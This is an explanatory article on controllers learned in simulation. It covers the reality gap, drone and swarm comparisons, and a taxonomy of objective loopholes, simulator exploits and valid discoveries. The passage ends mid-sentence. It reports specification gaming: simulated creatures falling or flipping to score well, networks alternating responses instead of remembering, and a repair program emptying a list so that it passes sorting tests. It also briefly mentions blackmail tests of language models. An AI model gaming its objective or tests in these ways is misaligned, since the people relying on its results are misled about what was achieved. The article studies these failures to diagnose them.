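# Unintended behaviours that learning systems find in simulation, and when they help or harm

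## How a controller is learned in simulation

Any machine that acts on its own, from a walking robot to a program that plays a board game, needs a rule for what to do next. Traditionally, an engineer designs that rule. A computer can instead find one by trial and error. A program tries a way of behaving, scores the result, changes something and tries again, often millions of times. Most of these trials happen in simulation because real machines are slow, expensive and breakable.

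Training often produces behaviours that surprise the people who set it up. Some are better than anything engineers had designed. Others are useless outside the simulation, because they depend on a mistake in it or because the scoring rule rewarded something its author didn't intend.

A six-legged robot that must walk fast is a simple example of this process. In *Robots that can adapt like animals*, Cully, Clune and colleagues (2014) wanted such a robot to find a new way to walk in under two minutes after losing a leg. For that they first needed a large stock of ways to walk, which they generated in simulation.

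### Policy, objective and simulator

A *policy*, or *controller*, is the rule that turns what a system senses into what it does. Cully and colleagues' robot has 18 motors and a very simple policy. Each joint swings back and forth in a fixed rhythm, and 36 numbers set the size of the swings, their timing relative to one another and the share of each cycle that a joint spends in each position. Changing these numbers changes how the robot walks and can stop it from walking at all.

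The *objective* is the number that the learner has to increase. Researchers call it fitness in evolutionary methods and reward in reinforcement learning. Here it is walking speed. A person who hears "walk fast" assumes without noticing that this includes staying upright, stepping on the feet and sparing the motors, but the search uses only speed.

A *simulator* is a program that computes the result of each action, so that nobody has to try the action on a real machine. A robot simulator is usually a *physics engine*, which programmers write from the equations of motion to simulate bodies, forces and contacts. It stores the position and velocity of every part of the robot, calculates the forces from the motors and from the feet pressing on the ground, updates the positions and velocities for a small step in time, and repeats. Cully and colleagues used a physics engine called the Open Dynamics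 Engine.

### Learning by evolution

An *evolutionary algorithm* randomly varies a population of candidates and breeds from those with the best fitness. In the simplest version, a program creates random gaits, simulates them all, replaces the slow ones with altered copies of the fast ones, and repeats the cycle. *Leveraging Evolutionary Algorithms for Feasible Hexapod Locomotion Across Uneven Terrain* (2022) describes such a run, with 200 gaits over 23 generations. The best gait took a simulated six-legged robot just over 6 metres across rough ground and obstacles in 90 seconds.

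Cully and colleagues used a variant called MAP-Elites, which keeps the best gait of each type instead of the best gait overall. They defined a gait's type by the fraction of time each of the six legs touches the ground. Each fraction can take five values (0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1), so there are 5⁶ = 15,625 types, and the program has one slot for each.

The search starts with random sets of 36 numbers. The program simulates each one, measures its speed and its six fractions, and puts it in the matching slot. It then repeatedly picks a stored gait at random, copies it, alters the copy at random and simulates the result. If the matching slot is empty, the program stores the new gait there; otherwise it keeps the faster of the two. An altered copy of a gait that drags its left middle leg may well be a decent example of a quite different type, so searching for all the types together is faster than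 searching for each separately.

Cully and colleagues ran this loop 40 million times over about two weeks on one multi-core computer, which produced roughly 13,000 different gaits. The real, undamaged robot then tried a few of the most promising ones and settled on a gait with a median speed of 0.32 metres per second. The tripod, a widely used hand-designed gait in which three legs support the body while the other three swing forward, reached 0.24 on the same robot. The researchers had chosen the rhythmic form of the movement and the six fractions, but not the gait itself.

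### Learning by reinforcement

*Reinforcement learning* is learning by trial and error which actions bring the most reward over time. An evolutionary algorithm like the one above scores each gait once, at the end of the walk, whereas reinforcement learning gives a reward at every step and uses these rewards to work out which individual actions were worth taking.

In *Learning Natural and Robust Hexapod Locomotion over Complex Terrains via Motion Priors*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained a 25.5-kilogram six-legged robot this way. Their policy is a neural network, a function with many adjustable numbers. Fifty times a second, it takes in 42 sensor readings (the angle and speed of each joint, how fast the body is rotating, and which way is down), its previous action, and a commanded velocity. It then outputs a target position for each of the 18 joints.

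The objective is a sum of twelve terms. Two give points for matching the commanded velocity, so the task is to follow orders about speed; for a robot that should simply go as fast as possible, forward speed would take their place. Nine are penalties, for bouncing, collisions, jerky changes of action, excessive torque and so on. The last term gives points for style, and Liu and colleagues had a practical reason to add it: with reward terms borrowed from four-legged robots, six-legged ones typically fail to develop a tripod gait at all. So they trained a second network, the discriminator, to tell the policy's movements from a set of reference tripod movements. The discriminator's output $D$ should be near 1 for reference movements and near −1 for the policy's own, and the style reward is

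$$r^s = \max\left[0,\; 1 - 0.25\,(D-1)^2\right],$$

a full point when the policy's movement passes for a reference one and nothing when $D$ falls to −1. When the researchers left this term out, the simulated robot jittered, strayed from its commanded velocity and did worse on stairs.

Written out, the quantity that training tries to increase is

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t} \gamma^t r_t\right],$$

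where $\theta$ stands for the adjustable numbers in the network, $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, and $\gamma$ is a discount factor, typically a little below 1, which makes later reward count for less. The $\mathbb{E}$ means an average over everything that chance might do.

Training starts with a network whose actions are roughly random. The simulator runs 4,096 copies of the robot at once, in episodes of up to 20 seconds. A second network, the critic, estimates how much reward will follow from each situation. The learning algorithm adjusts $\theta$ to make an action more likely in similar situations if it led to more reward than the critic estimated, and less likely if it led to less. The algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization, keeps each adjustment small because the data came from the old policy and soon stops being a good guide to the new one. The simulated robots then run again with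 the adjusted policy. Training took about 35 hours on a single graphics card, and the real robot walked using the resulting policy without further training.

Although the details differ, both loops keep whatever raises the score, and neither includes a step where someone checks whether the gait makes sense.

### Why simulate, and what it costs

Speed is an obvious reason to train in simulation. Cully and colleagues' real, undamaged robot took a median of 24 seconds to complete three trials, or 8 seconds each. At that rate, 40 million trials would take about ten years of continuous walking, not counting battery changes and repairs. In Liu and colleagues' setup, one round of full-length episodes gives nearly 23 hours of simulated walking experience.

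Simulation can also save money and prevent injuries. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (2025), a survey of the subject, closes by recommending simulation as a cost-effective way to develop the next generation of robots. Early in training, a policy is close to random, and a 25-kilogram metal robot moving at random can damage itself or hurt someone, whereas a simulated fall does no harm.

A simulator can also provide measurements that are hard to get on a real robot. Liu and colleagues gave their critic the ground friction, the forces on every foot and the exact shape of the terrain. The policy did not receive these, so it could run on the real robot without them.

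The price of all this is that the simulator is not the world. *Sim-to-Real Room-Mediated Object-Goal Navigation with ROS 2 and Nav2* (2026) puts the trouble down to simplified sensing, simplified actuation and simplified physical interaction. Real motors lag, real sensors are noisy, and real feet slip in ways that a few lines of contact equations don't capture. The *reality gap* is the difference between how a policy performs in simulation and how it performs on the real system. For a policy $\pi$ it is

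$$J_{\text{sim}}(\pi) - J_{\text{real}}(\pi),$$

where both terms measure the same objective. A small gap doesn't make a policy good, since a robot that falls over immediately in both places has no gap at all. What hurts is a high score in simulation with a low one in reality. Cully and colleagues planned for this: they treated every speed in their collection of 13,000 gaits as a low-confidence prediction until the real robot had tried the gait.

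### How a program can surprise its author

In these loops, the computer executes only the instructions in the code, so it seems odd that the result could surprise the person who wrote them.

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) defines *surprise* as observing an outcome that differs significantly from expectations, whether those came from intuition, past experience or theory. Surprise in this sense depends on the observer, so two people can watch the same robot and disagree about whether its behaviour is surprising. The paper also adopts a standard definition from creativity research, under which something is *creative* if it is both original and effective.

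A surprising gait that gets the robot nowhere is not creative. The word "effective" is also ambiguous, because a gait can be very effective at raising the score but useless to the person who wanted a walking robot.

To explain how surprise is possible, Lehman and colleagues cite Alan Turing's 1936 work and the well-known result that, for many programs, nobody can predict the outcome without running them. This is true, but less relevant here than it might seem. Turing's result rules out a general method that works for every possible program, including ones that may never stop. The search for six-legged gaits is set to stop after 40 million rounds, so its outcome can be computed by running it for two weeks.

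The more practical explanation is that nobody knows a shortcut for predicting the result. If each of the 36 numbers had only five settings, there would be 5³⁶ possible gaits, more than 10²⁵. The search tries a tiny fraction of them along a random path, and the speed of each gait depends on many small physics steps in sequence. The programmers wrote a way to vary gaits and a way to score them, but they can know both thoroughly and still not know which gait will win.

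Many of these unintended behaviours have a simple explanation, and a reader who knows it can easily conclude that the researchers should have seen the behaviour coming. Lehman and colleagues warn about this hindsight bias, the habit of overestimating how predictable an event was once it has happened.

### Two collections of first-hand accounts

For a long time, researchers mostly shared stories about unintended behaviours by word of mouth. When a behaviour exploits a bug, researchers studying a different question treat it as a nuisance, fix the bug, and publish the experiment that finally worked. To get the stories on record, Lehman and colleagues sent a call to the mailing lists of people who work on digital evolution. They selected 32 anecdotes from 90 submissions, representing the work of over 50 researchers, and published them in the journal *Artificial Life* in 2020. Everyone behind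 a selected submission became a co-author, so the accounts are first-hand.

A sequel, *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, August 2026), moved beyond evolution to reinforcement learning, language models and automated scientific research. It presents 26 anecdotes representing over 100 researchers. Sixteen are newly documented accounts from the scientists themselves, and the other ten come from public descriptions such as interviews and papers, in some cases with follow-up questions to the people involved. The collection mostly leaves out staged tests, such as scenarios built to find out whether a model will blackmail someone, so the behaviour it covers generally turned up while people were trying to do something else. The two projects are not fully independent, as Joel Lehman and Jeff Clune worked on both.

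The collections are strong evidence that these behaviours exist, and they show that the behaviours occur in many laboratories and under very different methods. Dharna and colleagues point out that evolutionary algorithms and reinforcement learning have produced closely related exploits, so no single algorithm is the cause.

Neither collection can show how often surprises occur, because neither has a reliable count of the surprises or any count of the experiments. The organisers asked for surprises, so people had no reason to report results they expected, and then picked the best of what they received. But an unknown number of surprises never reached the organisers, because people forgot them, retired, or fixed the simulator without telling anyone.

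Lehman and colleagues suggest that a survey could measure how often researchers experience surprise, which implies that their own collection doesn't. They nevertheless conclude that surprise in digital evolution is "common, rather than a rare exception". The variety of their cases supports the claim that surprise can happen almost anywhere. But someone training a six-legged robot could not learn from either collection whether the odds of a bizarre gait are one in two or one in a thousand.

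## What a hand-designed controller knows and what a learned one knows

Much of what an engineer knows about walking never appears in the code, so the search can't use it, and training can end in a bizarre gait. It is harder to say how often this happens.

*How Agility Robotics crosses the Sim2Real gap with NVIDIA Isaac Lab* (Velagapudi, 2024) describes hand-designed and learned controllers on the same machine, a humanoid robot called Digit with 28 degrees of freedom (independent ways for its joints to move). Velagapudi is chief technology officer of Agility Robotics, which makes Digit. In many cases the company uses a hand-designed controller. A simplified physics model of Digit runs on the robot's own computer and works out, for example, where the next foot should land. A second calculation uses the mass and inertia of each limb to find the torque that every joint needs to get the foot there.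 The controller repeats these calculations hundreds or thousands of times a second. To write it, the engineers have to list every physical detail that might matter, from the friction of the ground to the errors of the joint sensors.

With reinforcement learning, engineers no longer need to know exactly how the ground will behave. In Velagapudi's words, the method "trades off modeling effort for computational effort", and it can find movements close to the robot's physical limits even if nobody knows what they are. But some of Digit's early learned policies walked steadily in simulation and then slipped wildly on a real floor. It took the engineers six months to find out that the simulated toes hit the ground differently from the real ones, which no amount of training in that simulator could have revealed.

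### Three premises

Cases like this suggest a general claim: a learned controller knows only what works in the environment where it trained. "Know" is a loose word here, since a policy is a set of numbers. It means that some fact about the world, or some wish of the designer, influenced those numbers. The claim rests on three premises:

1. Only the scores of behaviours tried in training shape the policy.
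2. Behaviours that score alike are alike to the learner.
3. Intentions that never change the score leave no trace in the policy.

For the simplest kind of reinforcement learning, all three follow from the mathematics. Suppose a robot makes one complete run, $\tau$, through the states $x_0, x_1, \dots$ with the actions $u_0, u_1, \dots$. Under a policy $\pi_\theta$ with adjustable numbers $\theta$, the probability of that run is

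$$p_\theta(\tau) = p(x_0)\prod_t \pi_\theta(u_t \mid x_t)\; p(x_{t+1} \mid x_t, u_t).$$

The first factor is the chance of starting in that state, the second is the policy's chance of choosing that action, and the third is the physics, which determines what happens next. To improve the policy, the algorithm has to know how the expected reward changes with $\theta$. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and only the policy's terms contain $\theta$, so the starting state and the physics disappear when one takes the derivative. What remains is the formula that Song, Romero and colleagues (2023), in *Reaching the Limit in Autonomous Racing*, give for training a racing drone:

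$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(u_t \mid x_t)\, R(\tau)\right],$$

where $R(\tau)$ is the total reward of the run. In words: let the policy act, then make the actions it took more likely in proportion to how well the run went. Proximal Policy Optimization, the algorithm that trained Liu and colleagues' six-legged robot, is a more cautious version of this.

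The physics drops out of the formula, which is convenient because nobody has to give the learner equations of motion. But it also means that the physics can affect the policy only through runs that took place. Two runs with the same $R(\tau)$ get the same weight, whether the robot walked or slid along on its back. Anything the designers want that doesn't affect $R(\tau)$ has no effect on the formula.

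The premises hold for evolutionary algorithms too, which use only the measurements that the researchers chose to take.

Behaviours with equal scores can differ in how easy they are to find. In one experiment that Lehman and colleagues collected, simple robots often reached a lamp by spinning, because far more settings produce spinning than produce the textbook way of steering.

### What a designer rules out

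An engineer dismisses most possible designs without testing them, usually without noticing. These dismissals become visible when a search tries those designs. In another case from Lehman and colleagues, Christian Gagné and colleagues evolved a system of lenses that beat the best designs from an earlier optimisation method by a factor of two. It met the formal specification, but one of its lenses was over 20 metres thick. Marc Schoenauer used evolution to infer the layers of rock underground from the echoes of controlled explosions, with a standard criterion from geology as the fitness measure. The scores were very high, but an expert who looked at the layouts said that nobody with the smallest experience of seismic data would accept them as a solution.

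Nobody had written a rule against 20-metre lenses because no optician would have proposed such a lens. Experts leave many constraints out of their scoring rules for this reason, and they discover the omissions when an absurd design scores highest.

The same habit also makes designers miss good ideas. An engineer who assumes that a six-legged robot should use the tripod gait will never try the faster one that Cully and colleagues' search found. Much of what a designer knows consists of assumptions like this, which rule out a huge number of behaviours that nobody has tested. Some of these assumptions may well be wrong.

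### Networks that ignored the food

Kai Olav Ellefsen, Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Jeff Clune evolved neural networks that did not reflect what the researchers intended. They were studying catastrophic forgetting, in which a network that learns a new task loses what it learned before. According to Lehman and colleagues, the networks' connections could change during an agent's lifetime. Each agent met a series of objects, each of them several times, and got a reward for eating food and a punishment for eating poison. In every generation the researchers chose at random which objects were poisonous, so evolution couldn't build the answer into the network and each agent would have to learn it from experience.

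The high-scoring networks had almost no connections and ignored most of their sensor input. They did well because the objects always came in the order food, poison, food, poison. A network only had to reverse its most recent result to eat every second object, whatever it was.

In that environment, alternating is arguably better than learning. An agent that really learns which objects are poisonous has to taste each kind at least once and take the penalty for its mistakes. An agent that alternates needs only one result to match its choices to the order of the objects, and from then on it is always right. It also needs a much simpler mechanism. If the objects came in random order, the alternating agent would be right about half the time.

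The researchers wanted to study memory, but the networks would come to use it only if remembering scored higher than not remembering. The researchers had prevented one shortcut by shuffling which objects were poisonous, but the order in which the objects were presented allowed another. Shuffling the order too made the problem go away, so the learning algorithm had already been capable of the intended solution, and the fault was in the environment.

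### A circuit that worked on one chip

Adrian Thompson's evolved circuit is a good reason not to blame simulation for all such failures, because it evolved without a simulator. Thompson used a field-programmable gate array, a chip whose internal connections software can rearrange. He used evolution to search for connections that would tell a high-frequency square wave (a signal that jumps back and forth between two levels) from a lower-frequency one, and tested them on the physical chip. After 5,000 generations, the circuit could tell the two apart perfectly.

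Thompson's circuit worked only at the temperatures found in the laboratory, and it depended on manufacturing quirks of that particular chip. When he switched off the elements that had no connection to the main circuit, assuming they did nothing, performance got worse. Some subtle electromagnetic coupling between the elements was evidently contributing. Lehman and colleagues retell this story from Thompson's published work, and he is not one of their co-authors, so it is second-hand, unlike Ellefsen's.

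The system was trained in the real world, but its solution still failed elsewhere because the training had covered only one chip in one room. The claim therefore depends on the range of conditions the learner met, whether simulated or real.

A human designer would have treated the chip's elements as simple on/off switches and ignored any that were unconnected. A circuit designed this way can't exploit electromagnetic coupling, but it works on other chips too. This kind of simplification causes problems when it is false. When Thompson switched off the unconnected elements, he assumed they didn't matter, but in this circuit some of them did.

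### What people build in

People put information into a policy before the first trial, so the premise that only scores shape it is too strong. One way they do this is through the policy's structure. Cully and colleagues, for example, chose the rhythm of their robot's gaits before any trials.

Researchers can also supply demonstrations instead of writing an objective. In *Show me what you want*, Gharbi, Kuckling and colleagues (2023) designed controllers for a swarm of 20 small wheeled robots from five examples of where the robots should end up. Their algorithm, Demo-Cho, estimates an objective from features such as each robot's distance to a black patch on the floor, designs a controller for it in simulation, compares the robots' final positions with the examples, and revises the estimate. After 50 rounds, the controllers did about as well in simulation as those from two methods that were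 given the true objective, though Demo-Cho used 50 times as many simulation runs. The demonstrations still shape the controller through a score, but the algorithm produces that score instead of the researchers, much as Liu and colleagues' discriminator turned reference movements into points for style.

A policy can also start as a copy of a network already trained on something else. A language model, for instance, is trained on an enormous amount of human writing before anyone asks it to do a task.

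A learned controller reflects what worked in training, plus whatever people built into its structure, its score and its starting point. A designer's wish affects the controller only if it enters by one of these routes, however obvious the wish is to people.

### Equal in training, unequal in use

The premise about equal scores has a consequence that is easy to miss. Write $J_{\text{train}}$ for the score in training, and collect all the policies that come within a small margin $\varepsilon$ of the best one:

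$$\Pi_\varepsilon = \left\{\pi : J_{\text{train}}(\pi) \geq \max_{\pi'} J_{\text{train}}(\pi') - \varepsilon \right\}.$$

A flexible network can usually reach a good score in many ways, so the set of high-scoring policies may be very large. These policies score almost the same in training but can differ enormously in use. The training setup doesn't contain enough information to single out the policy people want, a problem machine-learning researchers call *underspecification*.

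Ellefsen's task was underspecified because, as long as food and poison alternate, a network can score highly either by remembering what is poisonous or by alternating its responses. If the order is random, the first kind of network keeps its score, while the second does no better than chance. Which kind training produces depends on the starting point, luck, and which is easier to find. Running the same training for longer does not show which kind will still work when the order changes.

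The resulting policy can still be a good one. Learned policies often work in conditions they never met in training, and any claim about what they learn should account for this. The best way to see when it happens is to compare learned controllers with more heavily engineered ones on the same machine and then outside the training environment. Researchers have made such comparisons for racing drones and robot swarms, with opposite results.

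### Drone racing

Song and colleagues compared reinforcement learning with *optimal control*, the main hand-designed approach to fast flight. In optimal control, engineers write down the drone's equations of motion and a quantity to minimize, and a solver finds the motor commands that make that quantity as small as possible. Model predictive control is the version that runs during flight. The solver plans a short time ahead, the drone carries out the first command, and the solver plans again.

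The task is to fly a drone through a series of gates in order as fast as possible. No solver can handle the whole problem in real time, so engineers split it up. In Trajectory Tracking, a computer takes hours to work out the fastest possible flight in advance. During the race, the controller minimises the squared difference between where the drone is and where the plan puts it at that moment. A second method, Contouring Control, follows a path without a timetable, balancing progress along the path against distance from it.

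The learned policy had neither a path nor a timetable. At each step $k$ its reward was

$$r(k) = \|g_k - p_{k-1}\| - \|g_k - p_k\| - b\,\|\omega_k\|,$$

where $g_k$ is the centre of the next gate, $p_k$ is the drone's position, $\omega_k$ is how fast it is rotating and $b$ is 0.01. The first two terms measure how much closer the drone has come to the gate. A crash cost 10 points and finishing the race earned 10. Because of the discount factor, it pays to get to the gates quickly.

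All three controllers relied on the same simple model of the drone, though training for the reinforcement learning controller also varied thrust and drag at random. Song and colleagues tested each controller from 50 random starting positions in that simple simulator and in a second one with more realistic aerodynamics, and then on a real drone. The table gives the average lap time and the share of successful flights.

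| Test | Trajectory Tracking | Contouring Control | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple simulator | 4.92 s, 44% | 5.03 s, 76% | 5.14 s, 100% |
| Realistic simulator | 0% | 5.34 s, 20% | 5.26 s, 100% |
| Real drone | 0% | 5.54 s, 50% | 5.35 s, 85% |

In the simple simulator, the learned policy was the slowest of the three controllers. The fastest possible flight uses full motor power all the time, which leaves none for corrections, and Trajectory Tracking crashed immediately after launch on the real drone. Designers also use inaccurate models, and Trajectory Tracking failed much more abruptly than the learned policy.

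In practice, an engineer would run the hand-designed controllers below their limits to make them reliable. Earlier work capped the thrust for Trajectory Tracking so that it finished every flight, with a lap time of 6.12 seconds, and an expert tuned Contouring Control on the track until it reliably flew laps of 5.8 seconds. The learned policy was faster than either, at 5.35 seconds, but only 85% of its flights succeeded. On a more powerful drone that the team built later, it completed 15 laps out of 15, including three with an old battery whose voltage dropped sharply.

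Reinforcement learning being a better optimiser does not explain the study's result. To test this explanation, Song and colleagues trained a policy on the same tracking cost that model predictive control uses. The policy followed the planned flight less closely than model predictive control did in both simulators, and both controllers got worse when the physics changed.

The difference may instead come from the objective. The team used one learning algorithm, without randomisation, to train two policies, one to track the planned flight and one to make progress towards the gates. Both flew well in the simple simulator. In the realistic one, the tracking policy failed, but the progress policy still got through every gate. Its flights passed closer to the centres of the gates, leaving more room at the edges.

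Song and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning won because it "optimizes a better objective". A tracking objective penalises every departure from the plan, even when the plan has become impossible. If the drone falls behind schedule, the controller still steers for where the drone should be by now, and may cut a corner into a gate. A policy that only has to reach the next gate can get there from wherever the drone is.

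This is good evidence for the objection that learned policies generalise, because the progress policy coped with physics that was absent from its training. The safety margin that helped it cope may still have come from the score. The policy chooses its actions with some randomness, so in training a flight close to the edge of a gate would sometimes have ended in a crash and lost 10 points. The critic's estimates of future reward were indeed low for positions near the gate's border.

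The learned policy also beat three professional pilots, two of them international champions, but a motion-capture system gave it the drone's almost exact position, and it reacted with less delay than a person can. *Race to Recovery* (2026), a paper on safety systems for cars that reviews this line of work, concludes that reinforcement learning has overtaken model predictive control for driving and flying at the limit of handling. It cites Swift, a drone system that beat champion pilots using only onboard sensors, which shows that motion capture isn't essential for beating people. It also cites a policy that set superhuman lap times in the racing game Gran Turismo, with a reward for progress along the track and a penalty for hitting walls. This objective is close to that of Contouring Control, but there is no planner in between, which fits Song and colleagues' explanation. However, these results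 don't test that explanation, because they compare the policies with people.

### Robot swarms

A group at the Université libre de Bruxelles has studied a similar question for over a decade with swarms of small robots, and its learned neural controllers usually perform worse than the alternatives. A swarm is hard to program by hand because the engineer wants the group to do something, such as gather on a black patch, but has to write rules for individual robots. The traditional solution is to evolve a neural network that turns each robot's sensor readings into wheel speeds.

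*AutoMoDe* (2014) introduced an alternative in which people write a small set of building blocks once, without any particular mission in mind. An optimisation algorithm then chooses the blocks, their settings and the links between them to form a finite-state machine, a controller that performs one simple behaviour until some condition makes it switch to another. A later version, Chocolate, has six behaviours, such as stopping, exploring and moving towards light, and six conditions, such as standing on a black floor. Its controllers are also learned, in the sense that a search picks them for their scores, but people decide much more about them in advance.

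Hasselmann, Ligot and colleagues (2021) ran the largest of these comparisons in *Empirical assessment and comparison of neuro-evolutionary methods for the automatic off-line design*. They compared nine ways of evolving neural controllers, from very basic to state-of-the-art, with Chocolate and a random walk in which the robots drive straight until they meet an obstacle, then turn by a random amount. The five missions included gathering in a shelter and ferrying between food and nest. For each mission, every design method produced ten controllers, with 200,000 simulation runs for each. The team then ran the controllers on 20 real robots, each 7 centimetres across.

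In simulation, the neural controllers did about as well as Chocolate and sometimes better, and both beat the random walk. On the real robots, the scores of all the designed controllers fell, but Chocolate's fell much less. The neural controllers did significantly worse than Chocolate and only marginally better than the random walk. The differences among the neural methods in simulation also disappeared.

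This was partly due to friction. Simulated robots slid past one another and along the walls, whereas real ones got stuck and bunched up at the edges of the arena. But the random walk scored about the same in simulation and in reality, so the simulator can't have been very inaccurate. The problem appeared only in controllers that an algorithm had optimised in the simulator.

Francesca had already suggested in his thesis that this happens because the neural networks have too much representational power. He borrowed the idea from statistics, where a very flexible curve can fit every data point, including random noise, and then predict new points badly. Even the simplest of Hasselmann and colleagues' networks has 50 adjustable weights, which can take any combination of values, and some combinations will suit quirks of the simulator that the real robot doesn't share. A controller made of blocks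 like "stop" and "move towards light" has much less freedom to fit those quirks.

The results fit this account and count against some other explanations. The choice of search algorithm seems to matter little, since the sophisticated algorithms did no better than the basic one on the real robots. *AutoMoDe* also reports a supplementary experiment in which the same neural network, trained with Chocolate's kind of optimiser, performed about as well in simulation as the evolved version, or slightly worse.

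A controller can evidently fail in a world no more complex than the one it trained in, although the reality gap is also often attributed to reality being more complex than any simulator. In *Simulation-only experiments to mimic the effects of the reality gap*, Ligot and Birattari designed controllers in one simulator and evaluated them in a second that was different but no more complex. Scores still dropped. They repeated the test with many other simulators sampled around the original, in case the second had been an unlucky choice, and got the same result. Ligot later described the reality gap as a generalisation problem like those elsewhere in machine learning, and found that tests in a second simulator predict real performance better than current practice does.

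Simulated scores can therefore mislead anyone who uses them to choose between controllers. A neural controller may do better than its rival in simulation but worse on the robot, which *On Mimicking the Effects of the Reality Gap with Simulation-Only Experiments* (2018) calls a *rank inversion*. In *Automatic off-line design of robot swarms*, Kegeleirs, Garzón Ramos and colleagues (2023) found one when they moved controllers between two types of robot with equivalent sensors and wheels, one about three times the size of the other. In simulation, the neural controllers beat Chocolate's on the robot they were designed for but lost to them on the other. Chocolate's controllers also transferred better on real robots. The swarms had three robots each, and the researchers call the study preliminary.

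The evidence is mixed. In Gharbi and colleagues' experiments, which also ended on 20 real robots, the neural controllers matched Chocolate in three of four missions. Each of those networks had been through only 10,000 simulation runs, compared with 200,000 in Hasselmann and colleagues' study. The shorter search may have given them less opportunity to fit the simulator's quirks, and Hasselmann and colleagues mention early stopping as a possible remedy. But the missions also differed, so this explanation is only a guess. The group that invented the modular approach ran all of these swarm studies.

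### When restrictions help

Removing a designer's restriction made the drone controller more robust, but adding restrictions made the swarm controllers more robust, so at face value the two comparisons support opposite design choices.

The restrictions were very different, however. The drone's planned flight came from a simplified model of the drone, so every error in the model went into the plan the controller had to follow. Much less can go wrong with Chocolate's building blocks. For example, a real robot with a light sensor can move towards a light even if its wheels slip a little more than the simulated ones. On this reading, a restriction helps if it still makes sense on the real machine and hurts if it carries over the simulator's mistakes. Nobody has tested this directly, and the experiments differ in other ways. The drone flew alone, for example, while each robot in the Chocolate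 experiments had 19 neighbours it could get stuck against.

Choosing good building blocks is also a different skill from combining them well. In *Automatically designing robot swarms in environments populated by other robots*, Garzón Ramos and Birattari (2024) asked three experienced designers to program five "shepherd" robots to gather, scatter or herd ten "sheep". The designers used the same blocks as an automatic modular method and, like that method, had to use simulation to discover how the sheep would react. Across nine scenarios, both the automatic method and evolved neural networks did better than the designers. However, these results come only from simulation, where neural networks had looked good before.

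## Three kinds of unexpected behaviour and how to tell them apart

The neural controllers for robot swarms and Ellefsen's food-eating networks both scored highly in training but disappointed the people who trained them, for different reasons. The swarm controllers had probably adapted to quirks of the simulator, so a more accurate simulator would have given them lower scores. A more accurate simulator would have made no difference to Ellefsen's networks, which really did eat the food and leave the poison, but did so without remembering which was which.

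An *objective loophole* is a behaviour that scores well without doing what the designers wanted, even if the simulator is correct, as with Ellefsen's networks. A *simulator exploit* is a behaviour that scores well only because the simulator is wrong. A *valid discovery* is an unexpected behaviour that does what the designers wanted and also works outside the simulator, such as the gait that moved Cully and colleagues' real robot faster than the tripod gait did.

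Two questions separate them:

| | Would it still score well if the simulator were perfect? | Would the designers accept it after seeing it work in reality? | What needs fixing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective loophole | Yes | No | The objective |
| Simulator exploit | No | It doesn't work in reality | The simulator |
| Valid discovery | Yes | Yes | Nothing |

The perfect-simulator test separates simulator exploits from loopholes and discoveries, and the acceptance test separates loopholes from discoveries. The labels matter because they determine the response, shown in the last column. A team that mistakes a loophole for a simulator exploit can spend months improving the physics and still get the same behaviour.

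Nobody has a perfect simulator, so people approximate the test. They can correct a suspected bug and score the same behaviour again, try it in a second simulator, or run it on the real machine. They have to do this without further training, which might replace the behaviour with a different one. The answer is also a matter of degree. Song and colleagues' racing drone was slightly slower in reality than in the simple simulator, but that difference is too small to make its flying an exploit.

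Measuring the reality gap will reveal a simulator exploit but may miss a loophole, because a loophole can score just as well on the real machine.

### Falling instead of walking

In 1994 Karl Sims evolved simulated creatures made of connected blocks. Each creature's body evolved together with the small neural network that drove its joints. To get walking, Sims used average speed over the ground during ten simulated seconds as the fitness measure. He hoped for clever limbs or snake-like movements. Lehman and colleagues, including Sims, recount that the creatures instead became tall and rigid and fell over. Some added a somersault, which carried them a bit further.

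A rough calculation shows why height paid. Suppose a rigid pole of length $L$ stands on end and falls without its foot slipping. Its middle travels $L/2$ sideways, so over ten seconds its average speed is

$$\bar v = \frac{L/2}{10\ \text{s}}.$$

A 10-metre pole gets half a metre per second without using a single muscle, and a 20-metre pole gets twice that.

Gravity worked correctly in this simulation. Real towers fall over too, so a perfect simulator would have given the creatures much the same score. Sims rejected them anyway, which makes the behaviour an objective loophole. To close it, he ran each simulation without friction or muscle forces until the creature's centre of mass reached its lowest point, and then started measuring. By then a tower was lying on the ground and could not gain speed by falling. The formula for speed stayed the same, but it now measured movement that the creature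 produced itself.

Even after that, some creatures evolved to wag a limb in the air and rock themselves forward instead of walking normally. Sims counted these as successes, since by "walking" he meant any way of getting across land.

### Jumping without leaving the ground

Closing one loophole can open another. Krčah (2008), in *Towards Efficient Evolutionary Design of Autonomous Robots*, also evolved bodies and controllers together, and his attempts to breed jumping creatures went wrong twice. Lehman and colleagues describe both versions of the fitness function. The first was the greatest height that the creature's centre of gravity reached during the test:

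$$F_1 = \max_t\, z_{\text{centre}}(t).$$

This mostly produced creatures about 15 centimetres tall that jumped about 7 centimetres off the ground, but occasionally it produced a tall tower that stood still. If the centre of gravity is halfway up the body, a jumper raises its centre of gravity to about 14.5 centimetres, and any tower taller than 29 centimetres has a higher one without moving.

Krčah then changed the measure to the greatest height reached by whichever block had been closest to the ground at the start:

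$$F_2 = \max_t\, z_{\text{lowest at start}}(t).$$

A motionless tower now scored almost nothing, but some very tall creatures apparently jumped nearly ten times better. When Krčah watched them, he saw a few large blocks, like a head, on top of a long thin pole. The creature kicked the foot of the pole off the ground and fell head first. As it turned over, the foot, which was the block whose height counted, swung high into the air.

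$F_2$ really was that high, although the creature was not jumping better. A real pole with a weight on top could do something similar, so this was another loophole. A third attempt could measure how far the centre of gravity rises above its starting height. That would rule out the tower and probably the somersault, but a creature that starts folded up could still score well by straightening its legs while its feet stay on the ground.

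A researcher who looked only at the scores could not have detected the somersault and would have reported a breakthrough. Lehman and colleagues advise people who train systems in simulation to look at the resulting behaviour regularly.

### A program that sorts nothing

GenProg repairs faulty programs by evolution. It makes random changes to the code and breeds from the versions that pass the most tests. *The Evolution of Automated Software Repair* (Le Goues, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) looks back on GenProg as proof that a computer could automatically generate useful patches for non-trivial bugs. But Lehman and colleagues report that when MIT Lincoln Labs tried it on a faulty sorting program, GenProg produced a version that always returned an empty list.

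The tests checked whether the output was in order. For a list of $n$ numbers that means

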